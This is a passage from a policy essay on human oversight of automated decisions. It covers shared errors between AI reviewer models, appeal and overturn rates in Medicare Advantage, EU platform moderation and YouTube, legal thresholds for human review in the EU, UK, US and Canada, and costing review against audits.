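The last row uses the accuracy and correlation that Hossain and colleagues found for smaller, downloadable models. A weaker model finds more of the errors because it is wrong about different things, but it also raises hundreds of false alarms. The figures come from judging answers to questions, and the correlation could be higher or lower for benefit claims. It should still be true that a second model makes each correction much cheaper and that most of the errors both models share never reach a person.

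Half the cases in the third row are errors, compared with 8% of all cases. A reviewer who knows that half the files are wrong will probably read more carefully, so the 60% catch rate may be too low.

Shared errors are a bigger danger in a sampling audit. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. An agency that lets a model label its audit sample will therefore tend to underreport its error rate, and will see no disagreements that might alert it to the problem.

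Using a different type of AI doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a specialised judging model. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) pairs every claim with its opposite, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. An agency could similarly ask a model whether a claimant qualifies and, separately, whether she doesn't. That would catch contradictory answers, but not a mistake the model makes consistently.

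People are still useful here because they make different errors from AI models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which pooled answers from doctors and AI models were more accurate than those of either group alone, since their errors tended to cancel out. Pooling separate opinions is different from asking a doctor to approve the AI's answer. A second model could gain some of the same independence from different records. Even an exact copy of the first model could have cleared many of HMRC's families if it had been given payroll data that the first model lacked.

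## Whether appeals can replace review

A reviewer working through a queue of refusals usually has only the file. A person who appeals can add to it, for example by sending a payslip the software never had or explaining that the threat in her post is a song lyric. Reviewers catch errors best when they have information from outside the system, so review on appeal probably finds more errors per case than checking every file, but it covers only the people who appeal.

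Let a be the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, r the overturn rate, and e the error rate among unappealed adverse decisions. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, appeals correct a × r of all adverse decisions and leave (1 − a) × e wrong. A decider can calculate a and r from its own records, but not e.

The share of appeals that succeed (r) can't substitute for the share of all adverse decisions that were wrong (e), because people with good cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make e lower than r. But people also appeal because they have a free afternoon or a doctor who fills in the form, which has little to do with how good their case is. The share of adverse decisions that are appealed (a) and r therefore give only a range for e. It is at least a × r and, provided that people who appeal don't have weaker cases than everyone else, at most r.

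### Medicare Advantage

About 33 million Americans get Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled people, through private insurers in Medicare Advantage. These insurers require approval before they will pay for many treatments. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

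So of every 100,000 refusals, about 11,500 go to appeal and insurers correct about 9,280. The error rate among all refusals could be anywhere from 9% to 81%, depending on the 88,500 that nobody appealed:

| Error rate among refusals nobody appealed | Errors still standing | Share of all errors that appeals correct |
|---|---|---|
| 81%, the same as appealed refusals | 71,400 | 11.5% |
| 40%, half as often | 35,700 | 21% |
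| 5% | 4,400 | 68% |

Across all 4.1 million refusals, the rates in the second row would leave about 1.5 million errors uncorrected in a year, and those in the third about 180,000. Under the cost rule, the £5 prior review in the earlier example paid for itself once 7.9% of decisions were wrong, assuming nobody corrected mistakes afterwards. Correcting 21% of mistakes raises that threshold only to 9.3%, while correcting 68% raises it to 15.4%.

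The trend since 2019 favours the second row over the third. In 2019 people appealed 7.5% of refusals. If those with the best cases appeal first, the overturn rate should have fallen as more people joined them, but it stayed above 80% every year. So the additional people probably had cases nearly as good as the earlier ones, and many of those who still don't appeal probably do too. (This is only suggestive, because enrolment grew by half over the same years and the mix of refusals may have changed.)

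An insurer could estimate how many unappealed refusals are wrong by having doctors reread 400 of them, chosen at random. If 40% were wrong, the sample would very probably show between 35% and 45%, which would rule out a rate as low as 5%.

KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment, so a reversal does not always mean that the insurer misjudged the file. The patient waits for care either way, but in these cases the insurer would avoid the appeal by asking for the missing documents before refusing, much as HMRC now writes to parents before it stops their payments.

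### A high overturn rate with few appeals

Appeals can succeed often and still overturn very few refusals. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires advance approval for only a few services. In 2022, people appealed 19.6% of its refusals of non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed 1.5% of refusals and won 63.9% of those appeals. Appeals therefore overturned about 5 in 100 ambulance refusals but only about 1 in 100 equipment refusals.

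Appeals correct even fewer refusals in the plans that Americans buy for themselves on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. People appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023, and insurers upheld 56% of the refusals they reconsidered, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*. Appeals therefore corrected at most about 440 of every 100,000 refusals.

The design of the appeal affects the overturn rate too. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in marketplace plans or in Medicaid plans run by insurers. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this may make Medicare Advantage insurers review first appeals more carefully. In 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid and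 43% in the marketplaces, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

The 67% covers only non-urgent requests at six insurers, so it doesn't show a fall from 80.7%. No one can repeat the calculation above for 2025, because the new federal rules require insurers to publish the overturn rate but not the number of appeals. An insurer that reports a 0% overturn rate may have had no appeals.

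### Complaints to platforms in the EU

Content moderation has the largest appeal system of the four fields. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to complain to a platform about a decision on their posts or accounts. In the Act's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions this way and platforms reversed almost 50 million (30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

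The 165 million complaints average about 41 million every six months. In early 2026, the EU's public database held over 3.6 billion decisions from the previous six months, according to heise online's *50 million times right*, so users contested about 1.1% of decisions. Most of those decisions concern product listings on marketplaces, however, and a merchant with thousands of delisted products may not care about one of them.

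*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* covers eight platforms that make a better comparison, all above the Act's threshold of 45 million EU users a month. They filed 630 million records in the second half of 2025, and their own reports for the same months list about 790 million actions. If all the complaints had gone to these eight, users would have contested between 5% and 7% of their decisions. Some went to other platforms, so the true figure is probably lower.

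At a 30% overturn rate, the platforms reversed at most about 2% of their decisions after a complaint. If 9% of removals are mistakes, as on Facebook, complaints corrected at most about a fifth of those mistakes.

Reversals can also help check what a platform reports about itself. TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8% of removals, twice the 2.4% error rate TikTok gives for its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025. The two figures cover different regions, periods and kinds of decision, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But if the reinstatements were right, at least roughly 4.8% of those removals were wrong, not counting wrong removals that nobody contested.

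### Who saw the post first

When software alone removes a post, a complaint may be the first chance for a person to look at it. Nobody can say how often this happens, because platforms label their decisions so differently. The database lists 43% of decisions as fully automated. The study found 91% for TikTok, close to the 93.8% that Social Media Today cited from the company's own report for the same period.

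Facebook and Instagram labelled none of their 237 million records as fully automated, even though their reports describe extensive automated moderation. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partly automated but reported elsewhere that software alone made a very high share of them. X reported that it made nearly all of its decisions without automation and on the same day the content appeared, which the study calls implausible. The 43% figure therefore probably understates automation on social media, but it is hard to say by how much because marketplaces make up so much of the total.

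The Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and not solely by automated means. They must also give the user a reasoned decision and, if the original decision was wrong, reverse it without undue delay.

"Supervision" could mean that a person reads every complaint, or that a person takes a second to approve an answer proposed by software. The second arrangement would bring back nominal review at the stage that is supposed to make up for the lack of review before the decision.

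Volume is a weak excuse for not having people review complaints. The 165 million complaints come to about 226,000 a day, and spending two minutes on each would take about 940 full-time workers across all platforms in the EU. Spending one minute on every restriction would take about 44,000. TikTok alone still has more than 3,700 moderators in the EU after its cuts.

Platforms don't seem to be handling complaints well so far. KPMG compared the independent audits that the Digital Services Act requires and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, with complaint handling among the worst. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not given users a proper way to challenge its decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

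### Taking the complaint outside

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*. That is about one for every 3,400 complaints users make to platforms in a year. Submitting a dispute there is free, and a decision takes 65 days on average.

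The Centre made about 10,300 decisions. It could see the content in 2,907 of them, and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. The other 7,378, or 72% of the total, were default decisions, which the Centre makes in the user's favour when the platform hasn't sent the content within 30 days. Counting these as reversals would give an overturn rate of 88%, but a default decision shows only that the platform didn't send the content in time.

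The defaults are concentrated in disputes where users have the most to lose. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts, which can hold years of photos or provide somebody's income, and the Centre received the content in fewer than 150 of them. For Meta's platforms, the figure was fewer than 100 out of more than 4,600. Sometimes the platform says it can't find the content, and sometimes it sends only the user's profile text. The platform formally loses every case decided by default, but the decision isn't binding, so it can leave the account closed.

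In the suspension cases it reviewed, the Centre sided with the user 35% of the time, compared with 52% for removed posts and 63% for harmful posts that platforms had left up. The suspension sample is small, and it is probably unrepresentative because platforms may find it easier to provide the content when they have a good case.

Organisations can partly make up for people who never complain by submitting cases themselves. digiQ, a Slovak group that works on online safety, submitted posts attacking Roma, migrants and others, most of them in Slovak, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed. Many cases in one language can reveal a weakness that scattered complaints might never show. But of more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ and two similar groups, the Centre knows of only a handful that a platform has carried out.

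### YouTube in 2020

YouTube showed early on what appeals do when prior review suddenly shrinks. In March 2020, it let software remove more videos without a person checking them first, because its reviewers had been sent home during the pandemic. It said in advance that this would take down some videos that broke no rules.

| YouTube's own figures | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
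| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 (2.7%) | 325,000 (2.9%) |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 (25% of appeals) | 161,000 (49% of appeals) |

The overturn rate was a useful warning here because the appeal rate hardly changed. If the same sort of people appealed in both quarters, the most likely reason they won twice as often is that the software was making more mistakes.

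But appeals corrected few of the additional wrong removals. If unappealed removals were wrong half as often as appealed ones, the number of wrong removals left standing would have risen from about 730,000 to 2.7 million, while reinstatements rose by 120,000. Users didn't appeal more readily as decisions got worse.

YouTube had also limited the harm by generally not issuing "strikes", the penalties that can close a channel, for videos no person had reviewed. It preferred to remove too much rather than leave dangerous videos up, which may have been right in some categories. By September 2020 it was bringing human reviewers back.

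### Why people with good cases don't appeal

Some people don't know there is anything to appeal. A job applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether she was rejected by a person, by a score or because the shortlist was full. Even where the law requires notice, people may not learn of every way to appeal. The Act requires platforms to tell users who complain that they can go to outside dispute bodies, but Appeals Centre Europe reports no progress on this and asks platforms to mention the bodies clearly in every notice. TikTok told a group of these bodies that it expected to improve how it directs users to them by the end of 2025, but it had not answered their follow-up when the Centre wrote its report.

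Others get a notice without a usable reason. "Your post broke our rules" gives the author nothing to rebut, and a claimant refused for "insufficient evidence" may not know which document to send. Some people also can't appeal in their own language. The Centre reviews posts in most EU languages, but its form is available in only seven, so an Estonian user has to argue her case in a foreign one.

Small sums discourage people from appealing even when they understand the decision. If an appeal takes three hours and the claimant values her time at £12 an hour, it costs her £36. Appealing to recover £300 is worthwhile if her chance of winning is above 12%. To recover £60, her chance has to be above 60%, and to recover £20, an appeal is never worthwhile. A claimant who has just received an official refusal will probably underestimate her chance, because she doesn't see how often appeals succeed.

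Appeals work worst when losses are small, and these decisions are often the first to lose human review. An agency that wrongly takes £20 each from a million people could receive almost no appeals, and its managers might conclude that people are satisfied.

Some people do not appeal because they fear the consequences. A claimant may worry that an appeal will lead somebody to reopen the rest of her award. A market trader may not want to annoy the platform he sells on, and a job applicant may not want to annoy an employer she hopes to try again next year.

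Lack of time matters most for the people in the worst position, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Goldberg*. Appealing is easier in Medicare Advantage because a doctor's office can appeal for the patient and has done it before, yet almost nine in ten refusals go unchallenged. A benefit claimant who has to do everything herself would probably appeal less often over a loss of the same size.

### Which decisions appeals suit

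Appeals can largely replace prior review when the affected person learns of the decision at once, can tell that it is wrong, has enough at stake to object, and gets nearly everything back if she wins. Account suspensions meet all these conditions. The owner finds out the next time she logs in, usually knows what she posted, and can have the account restored in full. These appeals still lack a reviewer who can see the content and whose decision the platform has to follow.

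Appeals can replace review of a decision to stop a benefit only if payments continue until the appeal is decided. The claimant then loses almost nothing while she waits. A claimant who goes 65 days without the payment may borrow at a high rate or leave a bill unpaid, and back pay won't undo that. Continuing to pay costs the agency money when the decision to stop was correct, and the judges in *Goldberg* divided over this trade-off.

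An appeal against the removal of a post about Saturday's concert fails the last condition, because few appeals are decided before the concert. In such cases, delaying the removal of harmless-looking posts or warning the user first makes more sense than promising a faster appeal.

For small deductions, appeals are better at detecting faults than at repairing losses. In the earlier example, one faulty data field caused 400 of an agency's 1,000 wrong stops. If people appealed those at the Medicare Advantage rate, the agency would receive about 46 appeals with the same cause, enough to find the fault. It could then pay the other 354 people without waiting for them to appeal. This works only if somebody looks for the common cause. Robodebt's officials accepted tribunal rulings against income averaging in individual cases but continued to average other claimants' income.

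Making appeals easier helps too, though it will lower the overturn rate because more people with weak cases will appeal. A manager who treats a high overturn rate as the sign of a healthy appeals process would see this as a decline. Suppose 100,000 refusals draw 2,000 appeals and 60% succeed. If a simpler form brings in 10,000 appeals and 30% succeed, the decider corrects 3,000 errors instead of 1,200. The 8,000 extra reviews cost £40,000 at £5 each, or about £22 for each additional error corrected.

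Appeals can replace less human review in hiring than in other automated decisions. Most rejected applicants can't tell whether they ranked 101st for 100 places or had their CV misread. By the time an applicant discovers a mistake, someone else has the job, and the employer can usually offer only a fair reading next year.

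## Which decisions the law says a person must review

An employer that gains nothing from rereading a rejected application will usually do so only if the law requires it. Few laws require a person to review every decision. Most set a threshold. Above it, some require review before the decision takes effect, some require it only when the affected person asks, and some require only that somebody supervise the system. Depending on the law, the threshold may be based on the effect on one person, how much a human contributed to the decision, what the system is used for, the sum involved, whether the decision goes against the person, a score for likely impact, or how many people the service reaches.

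### Effect on one person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on a person. Regulators read it as a ban, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody objects. Rijo lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person have a human step in, give their side and contest the decision.

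Whether a person must review a decision doesn't depend on what the decision is worth to the organisation making it. Refusing a state benefit has a legal effect however small the benefit is, and the GDPR's preamble gives recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision with a significant effect. Case C-203/22 began when a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that people in this position can get an explanation of the procedure and principles the software actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to put its case to the authority or court and can't simply refuse to answer.

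In 2023, the same court ruled that a score from the credit bureau SCHUFA counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

A hidden comment or a delisted product probably falls below this threshold, and an account suspension that cuts off somebody's income falls above it. Recommendation software is a less clear case. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, accepts in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that choosing what a user sees could meet the threshold if the consequences are serious.

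A system can do a lot of damage without any single decision being significant enough to require human review. Suppose a marketplace's software wrongly ranks 500,000 small sellers a little lower, and each loses €4 a month. Together they lose €24 million a year, but no single seller loses enough for the decision to be obviously significant.

The exceptions also allow many low-value decisions to be made without human review. Sweden's administrative law authorises automated decisions, so its social insurance agency can approve claims without a caseworker. In hiring, the regulators' 2017 guidelines give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications, who may need an automated first sift because nobody could read them all. The more people an employer rejects, the easier it may be to justify rejecting them without human review, whereas someone who judges oversight by total harm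 would want it to be harder.

The UK loosened its rules further on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. The new articles cover much the same decisions, significant ones made without meaningful human involvement, but an organisation now needs one of the three exceptions only if it uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Otherwise, it can automate the decision if it notifies the person, lets them object and provides human review on request.

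In the EU, the company with 10,000 applications for 100 roles has to show that an automated sift is necessary, get applicants' consent, or spend about 825 hours properly reviewing 9,900 rejections. In Britain, it can reject all 9,900 automatically and review only the rejections where the applicant asks for a person. If 2% ask, which may be an overestimate, that is 198 reviews and about 16 hours' work.

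### How much a person has to do

The EU and UK rules both depend on what counts as human involvement. The EU guidelines exclude "a token review", and in 2026 the UK regulator took the same approach to a hiring manager who glanced at candidates the software had rated red. Under the UK rules, those candidates should have been told that software rejected them and that they could ask for a person to review the decision.

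*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case in Amsterdam brought by four Uber drivers. Uber had deactivated their accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and the drivers disputed whether a person had really reviewed the decisions. In 2023 the appeal court found for three of them on this issue. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber, which had to prove that the review was real, hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

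The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings (*Automated decisions*, 2026). The finding covers 2018 to 2022, and the Dutch authority says Uber has since stopped the practice, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

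At €5 a review, the fine would have paid for 165 million reviews. But an organization deciding whether to hire reviewers will multiply the fine by the chance of getting one. If it puts that chance at one in 10,000, avoiding the fine is worth about €82,500, or 16,500 reviews. The chance does seem low. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority issued fines in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023, and that courts have annulled or companies are contesting close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

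Inspections that don't wait for a complaint would make detection more likely. According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the EDPB announced in November 2026 that its 2027 coordinated action, in which national authorities examine the same issue together, will cover automated decision-making in recruitment, including AI tools. Such inspections suit hiring particularly well because an authority can ask for reviewers' time logs, which rejected applicants won't see.

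California defines real involvement more precisely. Its privacy rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 and cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. A decision is exempt only if a reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must give notice and, in some cases, let people opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The rules bind businesses, not public agencies, so they don't cover decisions about benefits. They don't cover content moderation either.

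Connecticut's 2026 law on automated employment decisions covers any tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, meaning that it meaningfully alters the outcome, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). If a recruiter opens every file but nearly always follows the software's score, the software would probably fall outside California's rules but within Connecticut's. Connecticut's full notice duties start in October 2027. The law doesn't require anyone to review a rejection, but since 1 October 2026 an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to the software.

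### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would turn Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which software may decide alone. The contract exception would apply whether or not a person could have made the decision. This would loosen the current rule, under which the availability of an equally good human alternative can count against the organization making the decision.

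AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from the general ban. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposal to past cases. The study concluded that Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though a person could have done the checking.

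Another concern in the study is access to evidence. Drivers had used GDPR access requests to find out how Uber's systems treated them, and the proposal would give employers more room to refuse such requests, for example on the ground that the worker's real aim is to gather material for an employment dispute. A worker who can't see the records will find it very hard to argue that nobody reviewed her case.

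Member states resisted part of this. Their April 2026 compromise kept the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). It moved the Commission's point about human alternatives to a recital, an explanatory paragraph that isn't binding by itself but that courts use to interpret the law, so Uber would presumably still cite it.

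The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks can't start until the European Parliament has settled its own. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged as of December 2026.

### Type of use

The EU's AI Act lists uses in three of the four fields as high-risk: software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, software that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, and software that assesses people's creditworthiness. The size of each decision doesn't matter, so scoring someone for a €50 loan is treated the same as scoring them for a mortgage. Content moderation, the fourth field, isn't listed.

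An exemption from the high-risk rules covers tools that do a narrow procedural task, tidy up work a person has finished, look for departures from past decisions, or prepare material for a person to assess. It doesn't apply to anything that profiles people, so a system that scores applicants doesn't qualify. A program that translates claimants' documents probably does. If an exempt program regularly mistranslates one language, claimants who use that language will repeatedly lose out, and the high-risk rules won't apply to the program.

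The EU AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so simple software may not count as AI under it. The Act probably wouldn't cover a scheme like Robodebt, but Article 22 of the GDPR would, because it applies to any automated processing.

The Act also does not require a person to review each case above the threshold. Developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and organisations that use these systems must assign competent staff with the authority to oversee them. One trained person overseeing a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day might well meet these requirements, which is closer to the total-harm view than to prior review.

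These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May the EU institutions agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to dig.watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The Council was due to approve the agreement on 29 June, according to its *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). On that timetable, no employer, agency or lender has to meet the high-risk rules yet.

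Colorado has had a similar delay. Its 2024 AI Act would have let people appeal adverse "consequential" decisions in fields such as employment, lending and government services, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the Act to 30 June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect with a new law that the governor signed on 14 May. Mills describes the new law as requiring "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, but that was also the core of the 2024 Act, so Mills may be describing the old law.

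### Size of the sum

The EU's 2008 consumer credit directive did not cover loans under €200, so the loans least worth reviewing under the cost rule also had the least protection. It also excluded most interest-free credit. The 2023 directive that replaced it has no lower limit, covers loans up to €100,000, and includes most "buy now, pay later" credit. Member states must apply it from 20 November 2026.

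A borrower whose creditworthiness check involved automated processing can now ask the lender for human intervention. She can get an explanation of the assessment, give her view, and have the lender review both the assessment and its decision. If the lender refuses her credit, it must tell her that automated processing was involved and that she can ask for human intervention.

This right applies when the credit check "involves" automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. A lender therefore can't avoid it by having someone click to approve each refusal. That makes it a strong protection against nominal review in credit, though it only helps borrowers who use it.

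Reviewing refusals on request costs little. If a lender refuses 10,000 people and 3% ask for a review, 300 reviews at €5 each cost €1,500, or 15 cents per refusal. One reason so few would ask is that many people don't know they can. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's research found that nearly two in five residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention.

The directive still excludes some small credit, such as when a shop gives its own customers a few weeks to pay without interest. The directive doesn't bind the UK, so the £200 borrower in the earlier examples has to rely on Articles 22A to 22D.

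### Refusals and dismissals

Other laws protect people only when a decision goes against them. California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from firing or disciplining a worker based only on software output. A manager must support the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026).

SB 947 protects employees but not job applicants, so an employer can still use software to reject 9,900 applicants, subject to the privacy rules. An employer might also be able to let software give a worker fewer shifts, depending on how courts read "discipline". California has a similar one-way rule for health insurance. Software can approve care, but only a licensed professional can refuse it as medically unnecessary.

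Rules like these cost much less than reviewing everything, but they miss favourable decisions that are too low.

### Scored impact

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department answers a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people affected. The score puts the system on one of four levels, from Level I for decisions with brief, reversible effects to Level IV for those with permanent, irreversible effects. A person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but software can decide alone at Levels I and II.

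Most low-value decisions would fall into the lower levels. If the department wrongly withholds $60 and can repay it the next month, the harm is brief and reversible, whether it happens to one person or a million. Duration and reversibility are useful measures, but neither increases with the number of people affected.

The department fills in the questionnaire itself. A score above 50% means Level III, but a department that takes enough precautions, such as testing for bias and consulting experts, has its score reduced by 15%. A system scoring 55% can drop to Level II, which doesn't require human review. This may be reasonable if the precautions prevent more errors than the reviewer would have caught. Departments have to publish the results, so outsiders can at least check the answers.

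### Number of people

The EU's Digital Services Act sets the clearest threshold by scale. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess each year the systemic risks their services create, including risks to fundamental rights. The assessment must take into account how severe and how likely the harms are. They must then reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. The EDPB says a platform that identifies such risks will probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment.

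Severity and probability are two of the three factors in the total-harm formula, and the user threshold is a rough substitute for the third. This law comes closest to the total-harm view, so a million trivial mistakes can matter under it even if no single user has suffered much. It doesn't require a person to review each removal. A separate duty to have staff supervise complaints also applies to smaller platforms, though not to the smallest firms.

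The threshold is based on the number of users, so a platform with 40 million falls below it even if it restricts more posts than one with 50 million. The law also covers only online services, so Britain's tax authority and Workday would not have to assess systemic risk under it, however many people their systems affect. An equivalent duty in hiring would apply to any vendor that scores, say, a million or more applicants a year.

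### Do deciders stay below the line on purpose?

An organization that the law requires to involve a person in its decisions will prefer a click to a proper review unless somebody checks. Cigna's batch-signed refusals show how little review a signature can involve.

Splitting a decision between organisations can have the same effect. Before the SCHUFA ruling, the bureau could say the lender had decided, and the lender could say a person had looked at the score. The court was concerned that this would leave a gap in people's protection. Workday's argument that employers make the decisions could open a similar gap. This does not show that anyone divided the work to avoid the law, since lenders were buying credit scores long before the GDPR.

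A tool's label is also an unreliable guide to whether the rules apply, a problem the UK regulator found with employers' "decision support" tools. Canada's immigration department has said that Chinook, a tool that shows officers many visa applications in one spreadsheet, has no decision-making algorithm, which keeps it outside the federal directive. That may be accurate, but a tool that speeds up refusals can affect applicants as much as one that scores them. New York City's hiring audit law also leaves employers to judge whether their own tools are covered.

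Platforms can dispute how their users are counted. The online retailer Zalando challenged its classification as a very large platform, arguing that only shoppers who saw other sellers' products should count. An EU court rejected the argument in 2025 because Zalando couldn't separate those shoppers from the rest of its 83 million users.

"Buy now, pay later" credit is probably the best example of a business growing below a threshold. Much of it was interest-free, which kept it outside the 2008 directive. But customers also like interest-free credit, so its growth doesn't prove that lenders were avoiding the rules. Loan sizes would be better evidence. If lenders kept loans below €200 to avoid the rules, their records should show a cluster of loans just under €200 that fades after November 2026.

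There is strong evidence that decisions end up below the legal threshold for human review, but little evidence that employers deliberately keep them there. Whether it is deliberate makes little difference to the affected person. It should matter to a regulator, because an employer that misunderstood the rule may change after a letter, while one that designed its process around the rule won't.

| What the threshold measures | Rule and its state in December 2026 | What a person must do above it | Cheap decisions below it |
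|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on one person | GDPR Article 22: in force, with changes under negotiation | Review first, unless an exception applies; then usually on request | Hidden comments, delisted products, slightly lower rankings |
| Effect on one person | UK Articles 22A to 22D: in force since 5 February 2026 | Step in on request | Much the same as under Article 22 |
| Human involvement | California's privacy rules: apply from 1 January 2027 | Understand the output, weigh other information and be able to change the result; otherwise the business owes notice and sometimes an opt-out | Benefits, content moderation |
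| Type of use | EU AI Act: high-risk duties due on 2 December 2027 | Supervise the system | Content moderation, fixed-rule software, preparatory tools |
| Type of use | Colorado: 2024 Act replaced in May 2026 | Under the 2024 Act, hear appeals where feasible | Decisions outside the listed fields |
| Size of the sum | EU consumer credit directive of 2023: applies from 20 November 2026, with no minimum | Review on request | Short interest-free credit from a shop |
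| Direction | California's SB 947: signed on 30 September 2026 | Support a firing or discipline with other evidence | Rejected job applications |
| Scored impact | Canada's directive: in force | Make the final decision at Levels III and IV | Brief, reversible losses, however many |
| Number of people | Digital Services Act: in force, threshold of 45 million users | Assess and reduce risks across the service | Smaller platforms; all employers, agencies and lenders |

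## How to measure total harm and assign oversight by it

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess harm across their whole service, but it doesn't specify where to assign reviewers and auditors. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year about small payments (stream A) and 1,000 a year about places in residential care (stream B). As in the earlier examples, a review costs £5 and corrects 60% of errors. The agency can also spend £50,000 on an audit, in which staff sample the decisions, trace the causes of errors and repair the system. We assume that an audit halves the errors.

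| | Stream A | Stream B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of all decisions that are wrong | 2% | 5% |
| Loss per error | £100 | £20,000 |
| Total harm | £2 million | £1 million |
| Cost of reviewing every case | £5 million | £5,000 |
| Harm that reviewing every case prevents | £1.2 million | £600,000 |
| Harm that a £50,000 audit prevents | £1 million | £500,000 |

Stream A does twice as much harm as stream B, but a reviewer does far more good in B. The average review prevents £1.20 of harm in A and £600 in B. (A proper review of a care decision would cost much more than £5, but it would be worth paying for at anything up to £600.)

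The cost of reviewing cases rises with the number of cases, while the cost of an audit mostly doesn't. So the agency should compare the cost of reviewing one case with the loss that review is expected to prevent (p × q × L in the cost rule), and the cost of an audit with the harm from the whole stream of cases. Total harm is a good guide to which systems to audit and repair, but not to where to assign case reviewers.

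With £55,000, the agency could review all of B and audit A, which would prevent £1.6 million of harm. The same money would pay for reading 11,000 files from A, which would prevent about £13,000 of harm.

The audit may find nothing that can be fixed. But even a one in ten chance of halving A's errors would prevent £100,000 of harm on average in the first year, twice the audit's cost.

Some cases in A are still worth reviewing. At £100 per error, a £5 review pays for itself when the decision has more than about an 8% chance of being wrong. If the software could pick out 10,000 cases of which 30% were wrong, reviewing them would cost £50,000 and prevent £180,000 of harm.

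### How many cases to check

The agency doesn't start out knowing that 2% of A's decisions are wrong. It has to draw cases at random and have somebody decide them afresh. The number it needs is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

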